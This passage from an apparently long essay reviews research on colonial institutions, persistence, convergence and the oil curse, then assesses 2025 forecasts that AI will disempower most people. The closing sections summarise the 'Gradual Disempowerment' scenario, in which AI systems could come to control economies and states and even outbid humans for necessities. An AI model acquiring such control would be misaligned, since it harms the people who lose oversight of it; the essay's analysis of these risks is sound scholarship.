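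Melissa Dell used this approach in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010). From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish colonial government made more than 200 indigenous communities send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. This system, the mita, was extremely extractive. Dell compared districts just inside the mita's boundary with districts just outside it. Households inside now consume about 25 percent less, and stunted growth in children is about 6 percentage points more common.

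The mita ended two centuries ago, so something else must have carried its effect forward. Dell's explanation is land ownership and roads. The colonial government kept large estates out of the mita area because their owners would have competed with the mines for labour. Elsewhere, landowners had secure property and enough influence to get roads built, while peasants in the mita area had neither. Mita districts still have fewer roads, and a larger share of their people are subsistence farmers.

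This supports the claim that extractive institutions can do damage long after they end, but complicates the rest of the theory. Large estates worked by dependent labourers are a standard example of extractive institutions in Latin America, yet here the districts that had them did better. Dell argues that the alternative to the estates was a peasantry with nobody powerful to protect it from the state, rather than small farmers with secure rights.

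The statistical evidence is weaker than the historical evidence. Conley and Kelly's p-value for household consumption rises from 0.001 to 0.32 when they add a curved surface in longitude and latitude, and it is 0.19 with their full method. Kelly's artificial patterns do as well as the real boundary about 11 percent of the time. When Dell adjusts for longitude and latitude, the effect stays about the same size, but its margin of error is much wider. The difference in consumption between the two sides may well be real. But there is only one boundary, and interviewing more households along it does little to show that the mita, rather than some other difference between the two areas, made one side poorer.

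### African states and African borders

Stelios Michalopoulos and Elias Papaioannou studied African institutions that predate European rule. In *Pre-colonial Ethnic Institutions and Contemporary African Development* (2013), they combined anthropologists' records of how ethnic groups governed themselves with satellite images of light at night, a rough measure of economic activity. The groups ranged from those with no authority above the village to kingdoms with several layers of it. The homelands of the more centralized groups are brighter today, even when compared only with other homelands in the same country.

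This result is less sensitive than most to controls for broad trends. Its p-value is below 0.001 with Conley and Kelly's simple controls, so a smooth trend across Africa doesn't explain the result. The p-value rises to 0.16 with the flexible surface and standard errors based on five blocks, and is 0.05 with Kelly's method.

If the effect is real, it is evidence that local political institutions can outlast colonial rule. It is weaker evidence about whether inclusive institutions cause prosperity. In *Why Nations Fail*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a society needs some centralized authority before its institutions can be inclusive, so the finding fits their theory. But a centralized kingdom can also be highly extractive, and the anthropological records show how many layers of authority it had, not who benefited.

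*National Institutions and Subnational Development in Africa* (Michalopoulos and Papaioannou, 2014) tests the effect of present-day national institutions on development. European powers drew Africa's borders with little regard for the people living there and split more than 200 ethnic groups between countries. The two parts of a group share a culture and similar land but live under different governments. If the quality of national institutions matters as much as the cross-country estimates imply, the part in the better-governed country should be noticeably richer.

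On average, national differences in the rule of law and control of corruption do not explain differences in night-time light between the two parts of an African ethnic group divided by a border. This result probably differs from the cross-country estimates partly because African states are weak away from their capitals. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou find that national institutions matter more close to the capital and less in remote areas, where many of these borders run. People and goods also cross many African borders easily, which evens out incomes on the two sides. The border between the two Koreas is heavily guarded, and incomes on its two sides differ enormously.

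Standard errors that are too small create false positives, so Conley and Kelly's criticism can't account for a finding of no effect. A better correction would only widen the range of effects that the border comparison can't rule out. The finding is therefore a serious problem for applying the 0.94 estimate to every part of every former colony, but less of a problem for the claim that institutions matter where governments can enforce them.

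### Sugar in Java

An extractive system can also leave useful things behind. In *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy* (2020), Dell and Benjamin Olken studied the Cultivation System, under which the Dutch colonial government forced peasants in nineteenth-century Java to grow sugar cane for export. The sugar factories had to be among the fields, because cane spoils quickly after cutting, and near rivers that could power them.

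Dell and Olken checked whether the places where factories stood did better than nearby places that would have suited a factory equally well. They found these alternatives by moving the factories along the rivers to other sites with enough suitable land. The alternatives resemble Conley and Kelly's placebos, except that they are places where a factory could have stood rather than random patterns. There were also dozens of factories, so the result doesn't depend on a single boundary the way the Peru result does.

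Areas close to the old factories are now more industrialized and richer than the alternative sites, with better infrastructure and more educated people. The Dutch built roads and railways to move the sugar, and other industries later grew up around them. Each factory had a boundary around it that determined who had to grow cane, and Dell and Olken also compared villages on either side. Those inside had more land in common ownership, more schools and better-educated people, and they still do.

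The mita and the Cultivation System both relied on coercion, but the mita took men away to distant mines, while the sugar industry under the Cultivation System brought factories, railways and eventually schools to the places where the forced labour was done. Knowing that an institution was extractive is therefore not enough to predict its local effects a century later, because those effects also depend on what the colonizers had to build in order to extract.

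This comparison can't show whether Dutch rule made Java richer, because all the villages in it belonged to the same colony. The profits went to the Netherlands, and the system could have made the whole island poorer while leaving the areas around the factories better off than the rest.

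## Do bad institutions keep themselves in place?

The harm done by Peru's mita seems to have outlasted the mita. The vicious circle is the stronger claim that bad institutions themselves survive.

### Four links in the circle

Acemoglu explains in his Nobel lecture how institutions can keep themselves in place. Political institutions give some people formal power, for example when a constitution gives it to a monarch or an electorate. Wealth also gives some people informal power, because they can organize, sway legislators or threaten violence. Together, the two kinds of power determine the economic rules. Those rules affect how much the country produces and who gets it, and the resulting distribution of wealth affects who has power later.

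The circle therefore has four links, and the disputes about institutions bear on them very unevenly:

| Link | Disputes that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Power shapes the rules | Whether settlers' demands produced better institutions; whether dictators freely choose secure property rights |
| Rules shape total income | Whether institutions, schooling, disease or climate explain the settler mortality estimate; whether the death rates are reliable; whether democracy raises growth |
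| Rules shape who gets the income | Who gained from forced labour in Peru and Java; whether inequality rises within countries as they catch up |
| Wealth preserves power | Whether growth makes countries democratic; whether oil wealth works differently from other wealth |

Most of the disputed evidence concerns total income. But whether bad rules last depends mainly on the other three links, as some invented figures show:

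| Rules | Total income | Ruling group's income | Everyone else's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Extractive, with no loss of output | 100 | 35 | 65 |
| Extractive, with a moderate loss | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| Extractive, with a severe loss | 30 | 15 | 15 |

The ruling group gains 15 from extraction whether or not the country loses 30, so it has the same reason to defend the rules either way. Rulers would therefore entrench themselves even if critics are right that institutions hardly affect total income. A moderate loss may even help them, because it leaves them with as much as everyone else combined, instead of about half as much. Only a severe loss gives them a reason to extract less, and Acemoglu points out that they may be unable to, because if nobody trusts them to limit what they take, people stop working and investing anyway.

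### Why rulers turn down profitable reforms

A ruling group could in principle adopt better rules and take a share of the extra income. Acemoglu gives two reasons why it may refuse. It may have no practical way to tax the gains, in which case reform makes it poorer. Or it may fear that it will lose power if it reforms.

Suppose the group gets 35 a year now. Reform would raise this to 40 for as long as it rules, but there is a probability p that it loses power right after the reform and gets only 20 a year from then on. If the group values next year's income at 95 percent of this year's, reform is worth as much to it as a steady yearly income of

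40 − 0.95 × p × 20.

With a 10 percent risk of losing power, this comes to 38.1 and the group accepts the reform, but with a 30 percent risk it comes to 34.3 and the group refuses. A group that valued next year's income half as much as this year's would accept even the 30 percent risk, because 40 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 20 = 37. Patient rulers are therefore more likely to block reform, because they care more about the power they might lose, even though patience usually encourages investment.

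The model also implies that rulers are most likely to block a reform when they can stop it but would lose power if it went ahead. Secure rulers have less reason to block reform, which could help explain the growth under dictators in South Korea and China.

### Slow fading or self-reinforcement?

A gap between two countries can last a long time even if nothing maintains it. The table shows how much of a gap remains if it keeps a fixed share of its size each decade:

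| Share kept each decade | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

If a gap between two countries shrinks by 5 percent each decade, about 60 percent of it remains after a century (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). Anyone comparing the countries at that point would find a strong legacy of the past. But the gap is closing, and slow convergence can explain what remains without a vicious circle.

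A self-reinforcing gap reopens after something narrows it. A gap that stays at 100 percent for a century is better evidence of self-reinforcement, but it isn't conclusive, because a cause outside the circle could keep renewing the gap. If malaria lowers incomes every year, for example, the gap between malarial and healthy countries will last as long as malaria does, whoever is in power. The most informative cases are those in which one link changed suddenly, because they show whether the others restored the old order.

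Acemoglu also distinguishes persistence, in which institutions keep their original form, from path dependence, in which institutions change but where they started affects how they change. Costa Rica and Guatemala belonged to the same Spanish colonial kingdom, and both changed a great deal after independence. Guatemala's institutions became much more repressive than Costa Rica's, which he attributes partly to differences in farm sizes and to Guatemala's larger Indigenous population. Path dependence is easier to defend than persistence but harder to refute, because almost any history depends somewhat on what came before.

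### A century of income gaps

Johnson divides the former colonies into groups with low mortality (including New Zealand), high mortality (including India) and extreme mortality (including Sierra Leone). Income per person has risen in all three groups since 1900, but the gaps between them are about as large as they were a century ago.

The relationship between mortality and income has also barely changed in recent decades. The slope was −0.57 in 1995 and −0.61 in 2023, with a standard error of 0.08 in both years. This means a colony with 2.7 times another's mortality was about 43 percent poorer in 1995 and 46 percent poorer in 2023.

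This is hard to reconcile with the gaps fading slowly. If they had kept 95 percent of their size each decade, they would have shrunk by 40 percent over the century, which should be visible in the income data, even though the data are patchy before 1950. Something has probably kept renewing the gaps, but the income figures can't show whether it was institutions, climate, disease or education.

Johnson uses ratings from Varieties of Democracy to show that institutions lasted too. The project asks country experts to score corruption, the rule of law and government accountability as far back as 1900. The differences between the three groups hardly changed over the twentieth century. Nigeria scored badly under British rule, and independence in 1960 made little difference. India's score stayed about the same or improved slightly after independence in 1947, then fell from the mid-1960s. These ratings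 cover a much longer period than most others, but many are judgements about the distant past, and experts who know which countries became rich may score those countries' early institutions too generously.

Johnson concedes that saying early institutions have persisted would be too strong, because "many details have changed", and he argues for path dependence instead. This matters for the vicious circle because independence removed the colonial officials who had run the extractive system, so the wealth of one continuous ruling group can't explain why the gaps lasted. The theory needs an extra step, in which new rulers took over the old system and found it just as useful.

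Colonial history also leaves much of the variation unexplained. Acemoglu finds that settler mortality accounts for 41 percent of the variation in the rule of law among former colonies today. Even if all of that reflects colonial institutions, the other 59 percent comes from other sources or from errors in the ratings.

### Poor countries start to catch up

*Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) finds that the worldwide relationship between countries' incomes and their growth over the following decade has changed since the late 1980s. Between 1985 and 1995, a country about 2.7 times as rich as another grew, on average, about 0.5 percentage points a year faster, but between 2005 and 2015 such a country grew about 0.7 points a year slower.

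Income gaps grew by about 5 percent in the first of these decades and shrank by about 7 percent in the last. Even if they kept shrinking by 7 percent a decade, about 48 percent of today's gaps would remain after a century.

The shift towards convergence came partly from slower growth in the richest quarter of countries after 2000, and partly from faster growth in the other three quarters during the 1990s and early 2000s. Kremer and colleagues still find this trend when they leave out resource-rich countries, so high commodity prices probably don't explain it. But it has lasted only a few decades after centuries of divergence, and they accept that it could be a blip.

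Institutions and policies became more alike as well. Of the 20 measures that Kremer and colleagues could compare over time, which also include education and investment, 17 converged, meaning that countries with low scores gained more than countries with high ones. When scores are as volatile as Haiti's, some convergence would happen anyway, because a country at the bottom of the scale can only move up. The spread of scores is better evidence. On a democracy scale from −10 to 10, the standard deviation fell from about 7.5 before 1990 to 6 in 2015, so differences in democracy shrank by roughly 9 percent per decade. Much of the fall came in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed, so it may not continue at that pace.

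The spread of elections did not clearly make property safer. Kremer and colleagues report that scores for property rights, business freedom and political stability declined. But they warn that the organizations that publish several of these scores rescale them every year, which makes changes over time hard to interpret. A ruler can hold elections and still seize a rival's business, so the convergence in democracy scores is weaker evidence against the vicious circle than it looks.

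Catching up also doesn't show who received the extra income. In their 2021 comment *Growing Pains?*, the economists Rohini Pande and Nils Enevoldsen point out that inequality within countries rose while their average incomes were converging. If the gains went mainly to people close to the government, a poor country could catch up with rich ones while its rulers became harder to remove.

### Does each country return to its own level?

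Acemoglu and Molina (2022) argue in *Comment* that the apparent change is a statistical illusion. Suppose one country's log income always returns to about 11 after a boom or slump, and another's to about 8. Each country converges to its own long-run level, but the gap of about 3 between those levels never closes. A regression that ignores this gap will show no convergence. Its estimate can also drift over time, even if nothing about either country has changed.

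When Acemoglu and Molina give each country its own constant, they find that countries converge to their own levels in every decade, with no clear trend. The median country closes about 4 percent of the distance to its level each year, so half the effect of a boom or slump is gone after about 17 years. When they estimate the constants separately for each decade, the correlations between decades are above 0.95.

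This pattern is consistent with a self-reinforcing gap, because countries that move away from their usual position return to it. But the constants don't identify why they return. The cause could be a country's institutions, such as its courts, or its geography, such as its coastline.

Kremer and colleagues reply that the constants absorb any narrowing of the gaps between countries' long-run levels, which is what they want to study. When they let the constants change from decade to decade, they find that the spread between countries has narrowed since 1990. The high correlations are consistent with this. Suppose three countries have long-run levels of 11, 9.5 and 8, and later 10.8, 9.5 and 8.2. The correlation between the two sets of levels is 1, but the gap between the richest and poorest has shrunk from 3 to 2.6. The best reading of both results is probably that countries are keeping their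 places in the ranking while the distances between them slowly shrink.

The two teams disagree more sharply about whether institutions still matter for growth. In Kremer and colleagues' regressions, a country one standard deviation higher on political rights grew 0.6 percentage points a year faster after 1985, but hardly any faster after 2005. They suggest that institutions may matter less once they are no longer disastrous, or that the early studies found patterns partly due to chance. Acemoglu and Molina find no such decline for democracy. Using the method of *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, they estimate that democracy's effect has grown slightly, although the increase isn't significant at the 5 percent level in any of their four versions. That method handles lasting differences between countries better, so there is little reason to conclude that democracy has stopped mattering. But this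 dispute is about total income, and resolving it wouldn't establish whether rulers can entrench themselves.

### The fading mark of colonial rule in Africa

In *Is colonialism history?*, Maseland (2017) tests whether the influence of colonial rule declines as countries get older. He compares African countries at the same number of years after independence, such as Nigeria in 1970 and Mozambique in 1985, and follows them for 35 years. He looks at three features: whether the colonizer was Britain, how long colonial rule lasted, and what share of the population were European settlers.

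| Feature of colonial rule | Effect on constraints on the executive | Effect on income |
|---|---|---|
| British rule | Positive at first, no longer significant by the third decade | Never significant |
| Longer rule | Positive at first, no longer significant by the third decade | Never significant |
| More European settlers | Never significant | Positive and shrinking, but significant throughout |

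Over the same period, latitude and malaria risk became better predictors of income. Maseland concludes that colonialism was a large but temporary shock and that African countries are returning to their precolonial paths. He considers claims of lasting colonial influence "vastly overblown".

The decline in the effects of British rule and of longer rule is fairly convincing. Constraints on the executive are a volatile measure, which makes any effect harder to detect, but volatility alone wouldn't make the effect shrink steadily with age. The conclusion about colonialism as a whole goes further than the evidence. Nearly all African colonies had extractive institutions, so the study mostly compares one extractive colony with another. The differences may also have disappeared because the better-governed countries got worse. If two African countries start with scores of 4 and 2 and both end up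 at 2, the difference associated with their colonizers has disappeared, but both countries have bad institutions.

The growing influence of malaria could mean that disease now lowers incomes directly, as Sachs argues. But it could also partly reflect colonial institutions. The settler mortality theory links the same diseases to the most extractive institutions, and the three features of colonial rule in the study may not fully capture how extractive those institutions were.

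### Where the findings really conflict

Most of these results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Johnson compares Africa and other regions that were deadly to settlers with settler colonies like New Zealand, while Maseland compares African countries with one another. Differences within Africa can fade while the gap between Africa and the settler colonies stays the same.

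Johnson's results are harder to reconcile with those of Kremer and colleagues. If the gaps linked to settler mortality had shrunk by 7 percent a decade since about 2000, the slope of −0.57 would have weakened to about −0.49 by 2023, but it steepened to −0.61. One likely reason is that Kremer and colleagues' worldwide sample includes many countries that Europeans never colonized, such as China. Another is that they find stronger convergence when they leave out sub-Saharan Africa, and the colonies with the highest settler mortality are all in Africa. Poor countries in general have started to catch up, but the former colonies that were deadliest for Europeans have not. This would happen if the vicious circle were strongest there, but also if malaria were holding them back.

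### How strong is each link?

There is good historical evidence that power shapes the rules. In the second half of the nineteenth century, many Black farmers in what is now South Africa were prospering and becoming independent. According to Acemoglu, British and Dutch colonists resented the competition and needed cheap labour for their own farms and mines, so they took land from Black farmers to make them poorer. But the interests of people in power vary. China's rulers after Mao saw an advantage in growth, so knowing that power is concentrated isn't enough to predict a country's rules.

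Rules probably do affect total income, though by how much remains disputed. For entrenchment, the size of the effect matters less than its distribution.

The claim that extractive rules enrich the powerful is partly true by definition. How much more the powerful get than they would under other rules is an open question, and the cross-country studies can't settle it because they measure average income. The gain is obviously large in extreme cases such as South Carolina in 1860, where 57 percent of the people were enslaved and the law gave the product of their work to their owners. In a country with some elections, some corruption and a few protected monopolies, the ruling group's gain is much harder to estimate, and so is its incentive to resist reform.

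The link from wealth to lasting power is the least tested of the four. The closest thing to an experiment is the American South after the Civil War. Abolition and Black suffrage changed the formal rules suddenly, and southern states sent two Black senators and 14 Black representatives to Congress. But many planters kept their large estates and went on using coerced, low-paid Black labour. After 1876, the white elite took back control and used killings and local police to hold it. Johnson uses this history to show how slavery's legacy lasted, and it fits the vicious circle closely, because the old order returned after a shock that had removed its legal basis. But it doesn't isolate the effect of wealth, because the planters' allies also used organized violence and the rest of the country allowed it.

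Wealthy elites don't always keep their political power. American industrialists gained a great deal of it in the late nineteenth century, yet within a few decades constitutional amendments had introduced direct Senate elections and a federal income tax. The industrialists may have failed to block these reforms because they could not disenfranchise voters, whereas the planters' heirs could intimidate theirs.

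Extractive regimes can also destroy themselves. Acemoglu argues that extraction makes power more valuable to seize and gives more people a reason to revolt. The governments of Syria and Libya met the Arab Spring protests with repression, which led to prolonged conflict and crumbling states. In such cases, rulers may fall without better institutions replacing them. The evidence that bad institutions outlast their rulers is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular group can hold on to power indefinitely.

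## What AI forecasts take from this research, and how much it can bear

Two forecasts from early 2025 predict that most people will lose political power once AI can do their work, because governments and companies will no longer need them. Neither relies on the settler mortality estimate, and much of the history they use comes from research on oil states and from theories that compete with Acemoglu's, so doubts about his evidence affect the forecasts less than one might expect.

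### Two forecasts of lost power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well mainly because they can't run without them. People have some explicit influence, such as by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but more of their influence comes from being needed. In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of national output and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent, so companies have to attract human workers and please human customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI takes over these roles, people could still vote, but a government would lose much less by ignoring them.

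This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that keeps human administrators and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may grow richer but lose control over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible and even lead to human extinction, and that no one has a plausible plan for stopping it.

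*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on the incentives of governments and large companies. Drago and Laine think these organizations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the powerful by voting or revolting. They expect companies to first stop hiring junior staff and then automate jobs from the bottom of the hierarchy up. Once most revenue comes from AI, a government gains little by paying for schools. Talented outsiders also lose their main way to rise, since anyone with enough money can buy better work from an AI.

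The two forecasts disagree about who ends up with power. Drago and Laine expect that people who own a lot of capital when AI replaces labour will keep a permanent advantage. Kulveit and colleagues think even the owners may lose control to AI systems. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital isn't enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. This is also a counterexample to the last link of the vicious circle, from wealth to lasting power. But it gives ordinary people little reassurance about AI replacing labour, because the entrepreneurs still needed workers.

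### Which history the forecasts use

*Gradual Disempowerment* takes its history mainly from Charles Tilly, who argued that states developed more inclusive institutions because they relied on their citizens for taxes and military service. It also cites Margaret Levi's work on how far tax collection depends on voluntary compliance, but nothing by Acemoglu, Johnson or Robinson. Kulveit and colleagues add that South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, and that this helped turn them into democracies after two generations.

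That is closer to modernization theory than to the claim that institutions come first. Someone who rejects the settler mortality study in favour of Lipset's theory should therefore find this part of the forecast more convincing. But the Korean and Taiwanese examples are weaker than Kulveit and colleagues imply, because the order of events alone doesn't show what caused democracy.

The forecast resembles the vicious circle in one respect, since Kulveit and colleagues say that economic power can buy favourable policies, which then create more economic power. But in Acemoglu's version a ruling group defends bad rules because it gains from them, while in the forecast there may be no such group, and everyone may lose influence by following their own short-term incentives. The history of planters or kings defending their privileges is evidence only about the first process.

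Drago and Laine cite Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson only in a footnote, to support the claim that countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty. The footnote links to *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* and *Reversal of Fortune*, which are mainly about property rights and colonization. The forecast relies much more on research about rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing their people.

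Drago and Laine also cite much older examples, from work by MacInnes and colleagues on how competition between states affects their internal structure. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron later made it possible to arm large numbers of infantry, and power became less concentrated. This illustrates well how a technology can change whom rulers need. But we can't tell from a few selected examples how often such changes happen, or how often people have managed to resist them.

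### Does oil keep dictators in power?

The oil states are the best test of what happens when a government can pay its bills without its citizens' work. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no evidence that resource wealth makes a dictatorship less likely to become democratic. Their finding challenged the usual view of oil states.

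Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that the answer depends on the period. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Most of the two centuries of data therefore contain almost no information about oil's effect. Between 1940 and 1980, countries above and below the $100 line became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those below it did so at more than twice the rate of those above it. With a $500 threshold, the difference is fivefold.

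Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s, governments in the developing world nationalized the industry or negotiated much better contracts, so oil began to finance rulers directly.

Haber and Menaldo had also looked at 53 countries that relied on resources. They found that most had become more democratic over time, and concluded that at most eight had suffered from a resource curse. Andersen and Ross reply that this conclusion requires a comparison with countries that had no oil. If the oil states gain 2 points on a democracy scale while similar countries without oil gain 6, oil may still have reduced their gain by 4 points.

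Later work mostly favours Andersen and Ross. Lall filled in missing observations statistically and also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy only after the nationalizations. Ross (2015) reviews the literature and concludes that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, though he is not a neutral judge because he took part in the dispute.

Andersen and Ross's explanation is more convincing than a constant effect since 1800, but when they follow a fixed group of countries, only eleven are oil producers, and six of those are on the Persian Gulf. Neighbouring countries aren't independent evidence, as the persistence studies showed. Comparing each country with itself removes lasting differences between the Gulf and other regions, but not the effect of a regional change that happened to begin around 1980.

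The claim that resources slow growth is more doubtful. *Is the Resource Curse a Myth?* discusses a 2009 paper by Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad, who suggest that resource wealth may be associated with faster growth on average and have no consistent effect on institutions. Drago and Laine's forecast doesn't depend on the claim about growth. It would still hold if an AI economy made a country very rich and the money made its rulers harder to remove.

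### What oil can show about AI

The importance of nationalization raises a problem for the analogy, because the first recipients of AI revenue would mostly be private companies. Drago and Laine expect governments to tax them. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 percent of revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and Drago and Laine say a shift towards such figures would be a sign of the curse taking hold. But if AI companies kept most of the money, as oil companies did before the 1970s, it might strengthen them more than it strengthened the government. A country that used foreign AI might get neither the profits nor much of the tax.

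Oil also affected politics quickly. The gap between oil producers and other countries opened within about a decade of the main wave of nationalizations. This suggests that a change in a government's income could matter within ten years, which the colonial research can't show because it covers centuries.

The biggest limitation of the resource-curse research is that it mostly concerns dictatorships that stay dictatorships, while the AI forecasts also predict that established democracies will stop responding to their people. Drago and Laine themselves cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states with strong democracies avoided this. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its sovereign wealth fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson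 and Schmoll, finds that oil has not transformed Guyana's politics as the curse predicts, but Guyana has been producing oil only since the end of 2019, so it is too early to learn much from it.

Dictatorships with similar oil wealth can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and in each the same autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. Early deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman between 1971 and 2010, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

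This supports the forecasts in a way that the average effects of oil don't. Drago and Laine argue that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove the threat of revolt, and with it a ruler's reason to be generous. But even an oil-rich ruler needs soldiers and police who will obey him. No state has yet been able to do without them, so the research on oil and colonialism can't show what happens when a ruler no longer needs them.

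### Objections to the forecasts

Both forecasts answer objections that their authors expect, with uneven success.

Some work may survive because customers want a human to do it. Most parents, for example, would rather have a human teacher look after their children. Drago and Laine reply that the demand for teachers wouldn't give anyone a reason to pay for schools. This is a good answer if families have no income and governments don't care about them. But it assumes that governments will stop caring, which the forecast is supposed to prove.

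Another hope is that governments will redistribute the gains, but Drago and Laine think a country that did so could fall behind its competitors. The size of this handicap depends on growth. If output per person rose tenfold, a government could pay everyone today's average income with a tenth of output, which would be a modest handicap. If AI replaced many workers while output rose by only a fifth, the same payment would take about 83 percent of output (1 / 1.2). Competition is therefore most likely to prevent generous payments early on, before output has grown much.

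Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger reply that redistribution would leave people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. This would solve the problem of income but leave people with even less power. Similarly, they argue that checks and balances are not guaranteed to work in people's favour. The state can regulate companies, but companies can also lobby the state and shape public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

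Pensioners don't fit either forecast well. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. So people don't lose their political influence as soon as they stop being productive. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers who expect to grow old themselves, and no democracy has yet had an electorate made up almost entirely of people whose work it didn't need. The example suggests that voting can protect people for a while, perhaps a long time, but not that it can do so on its own.

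Drago and Laine also consider whether AI could end the competition that drives their forecast. Abundance could soften competition, but they doubt it would end greed or rivalry between states. A single dominant power could end it, but that power might be corrupt and impossible to remove. New tools for cooperation could help people avoid it, but Drago and Laine expect AI to replace workers before such tools are ready. That timing is a guess, and a large part of the forecast depends on it.

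### What Acemoglu expects from AI

Acemoglu shares the concern about democracy but doubts that AI will soon replace most labour. In June 2026, he told Fortune (2026) that huge productivity gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence, and that current models are still bad at too many parts of real jobs. They can't sense the mood of a room, for example. In his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by less than 0.53 percent over ten years.

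That prediction looks increasingly doubtful. Drago and Laine cited an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they don't show whether AI can sense the mood of a group, but at that pace AI would soon be able to do a large part of office work.

Acemoglu's political worries don't require such capable AI. In *Harms of AI* (2021), he warned that unregulated AI could automate too much work, push down wages and still fail to make workers more productive. Workers could then lose bargaining power without the growth that might fund compensation. He also thinks democracy was in trouble before AI became powerful. *The Nobel laureate who cowrote 'Why Nations Fail'* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he regards Donald Trump as a symptom of a problem that had been building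 for years. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, he blames liberalism's retreat on reactions to globalization and technology, on stronger authoritarian rivals and partly on the failures of left liberalism, his own tradition. *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by August 2026 he was directly linking the problems of AI to those of liberal democracy.

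He differs most from Kulveit and colleagues in how much choice he thinks people have. With David Autor and Simon Johnson, he has proposed taxing labour no more heavily than equipment and software, limiting surveillance at work, giving workers more say and funding AI that makes people more useful instead of replacing them. The three later added antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers' expertise. These policies make sense if a country can choose what kind of AI it develops. Kulveit and colleagues would expect a country that gives up profitable automation to fall behind others, so they regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps.

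### The Economist's criticism

In August 2026, around the publication of Acemoglu's book *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, The Economist called him "oddly unconvincing" in a headline. The article reviewed the old disputes about settler mortality, institutions and technology, then said they "could end up mattering a great deal" because Acemoglu worries about what AI will do to jobs and democracy.

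Acemoglu's defenders thought The Economist's article was really about AI policy. A Project Syndicate commentary in the Dhaka Courier accused the magazine of attacking his scholarship to weaken his influence on that policy. In *The Economist versus Acemoglu*, Ozturk also saw a deeper conflict behind the criticism, one more about inequality, weakened labour and the concentration of technology than about productivity estimates. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) also defended him but called his proposals too vague.

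The magazine's criticisms may be right whatever its motives, and most of them are much older than the debate about AI. But the old disputes are less closely linked to AI policy than the article suggested. Whether Mali's death rate was 280 or 2,940 doesn't affect whether governments should tax software like labour, though it has some bearing on Acemoglu's claim, in his Nobel lecture, that small differences in how societies respond to AI could have large and lasting effects. The Project Syndicate commentary says the real question is who should have power over AI, not whether every finding from 2001 holds up. That is reasonable in a debate about what people should want, but a forecast needs evidence about what is likely to happen.

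The economics blogger Noah Smith, whom The Economist quoted, said the criticisms were usually justified but didn't think they discredited Acemoglu, since most leading economists have published some shaky results. He also raised an objection about automation. In a 2026 paper, Acemoglu and three colleagues find that countries with lower birth rates had faster growth in output per working-age adult, and argue that a shortage of young workers led to more labour-saving technology. Smith asked how automation can raise wages in this case when Acemoglu argues in his work on robots and AI that it lowers them.

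Both claims could be true, because a machine that does a job nobody is available to do is different from one that replaces a worker. But then the effect of automation would depend on whether workers are scarce, and AI that can do most jobs would make workers less scarce.

### From colonies to an AI economy

The colonial research differs from the situation that the forecasts describe in at least four ways, and they don't all weaken the forecasts.

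The first limitation is that the evidence comes from colonies, most of which had extractive institutions imposed on them by European powers, whereas the forecasts concern countries that already have broad political rights. A theory of why bad institutions last doesn't explain how good ones would turn bad. If institutions of every kind tend to last, the colonial evidence is a reason for optimism about established democracies. Forecasters therefore have to argue that AI would change the conditions that keep good institutions in place, and they can't base that argument on the settler mortality study.

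The second difference is that colonial rulers needed workers and soldiers. This need often led to coercion, though Kulveit and colleagues treat it as a source of people's influence. Peru's mita and the seizure of Black farmers' land in South Africa both served to supply labour. Ordinary settlers in North America did better because they could leave or resist. The ability to withhold their labour protected people, and AI could take that away. It would also remove a reason to force people to work, so a future elite might neglect most people rather than exploit them.

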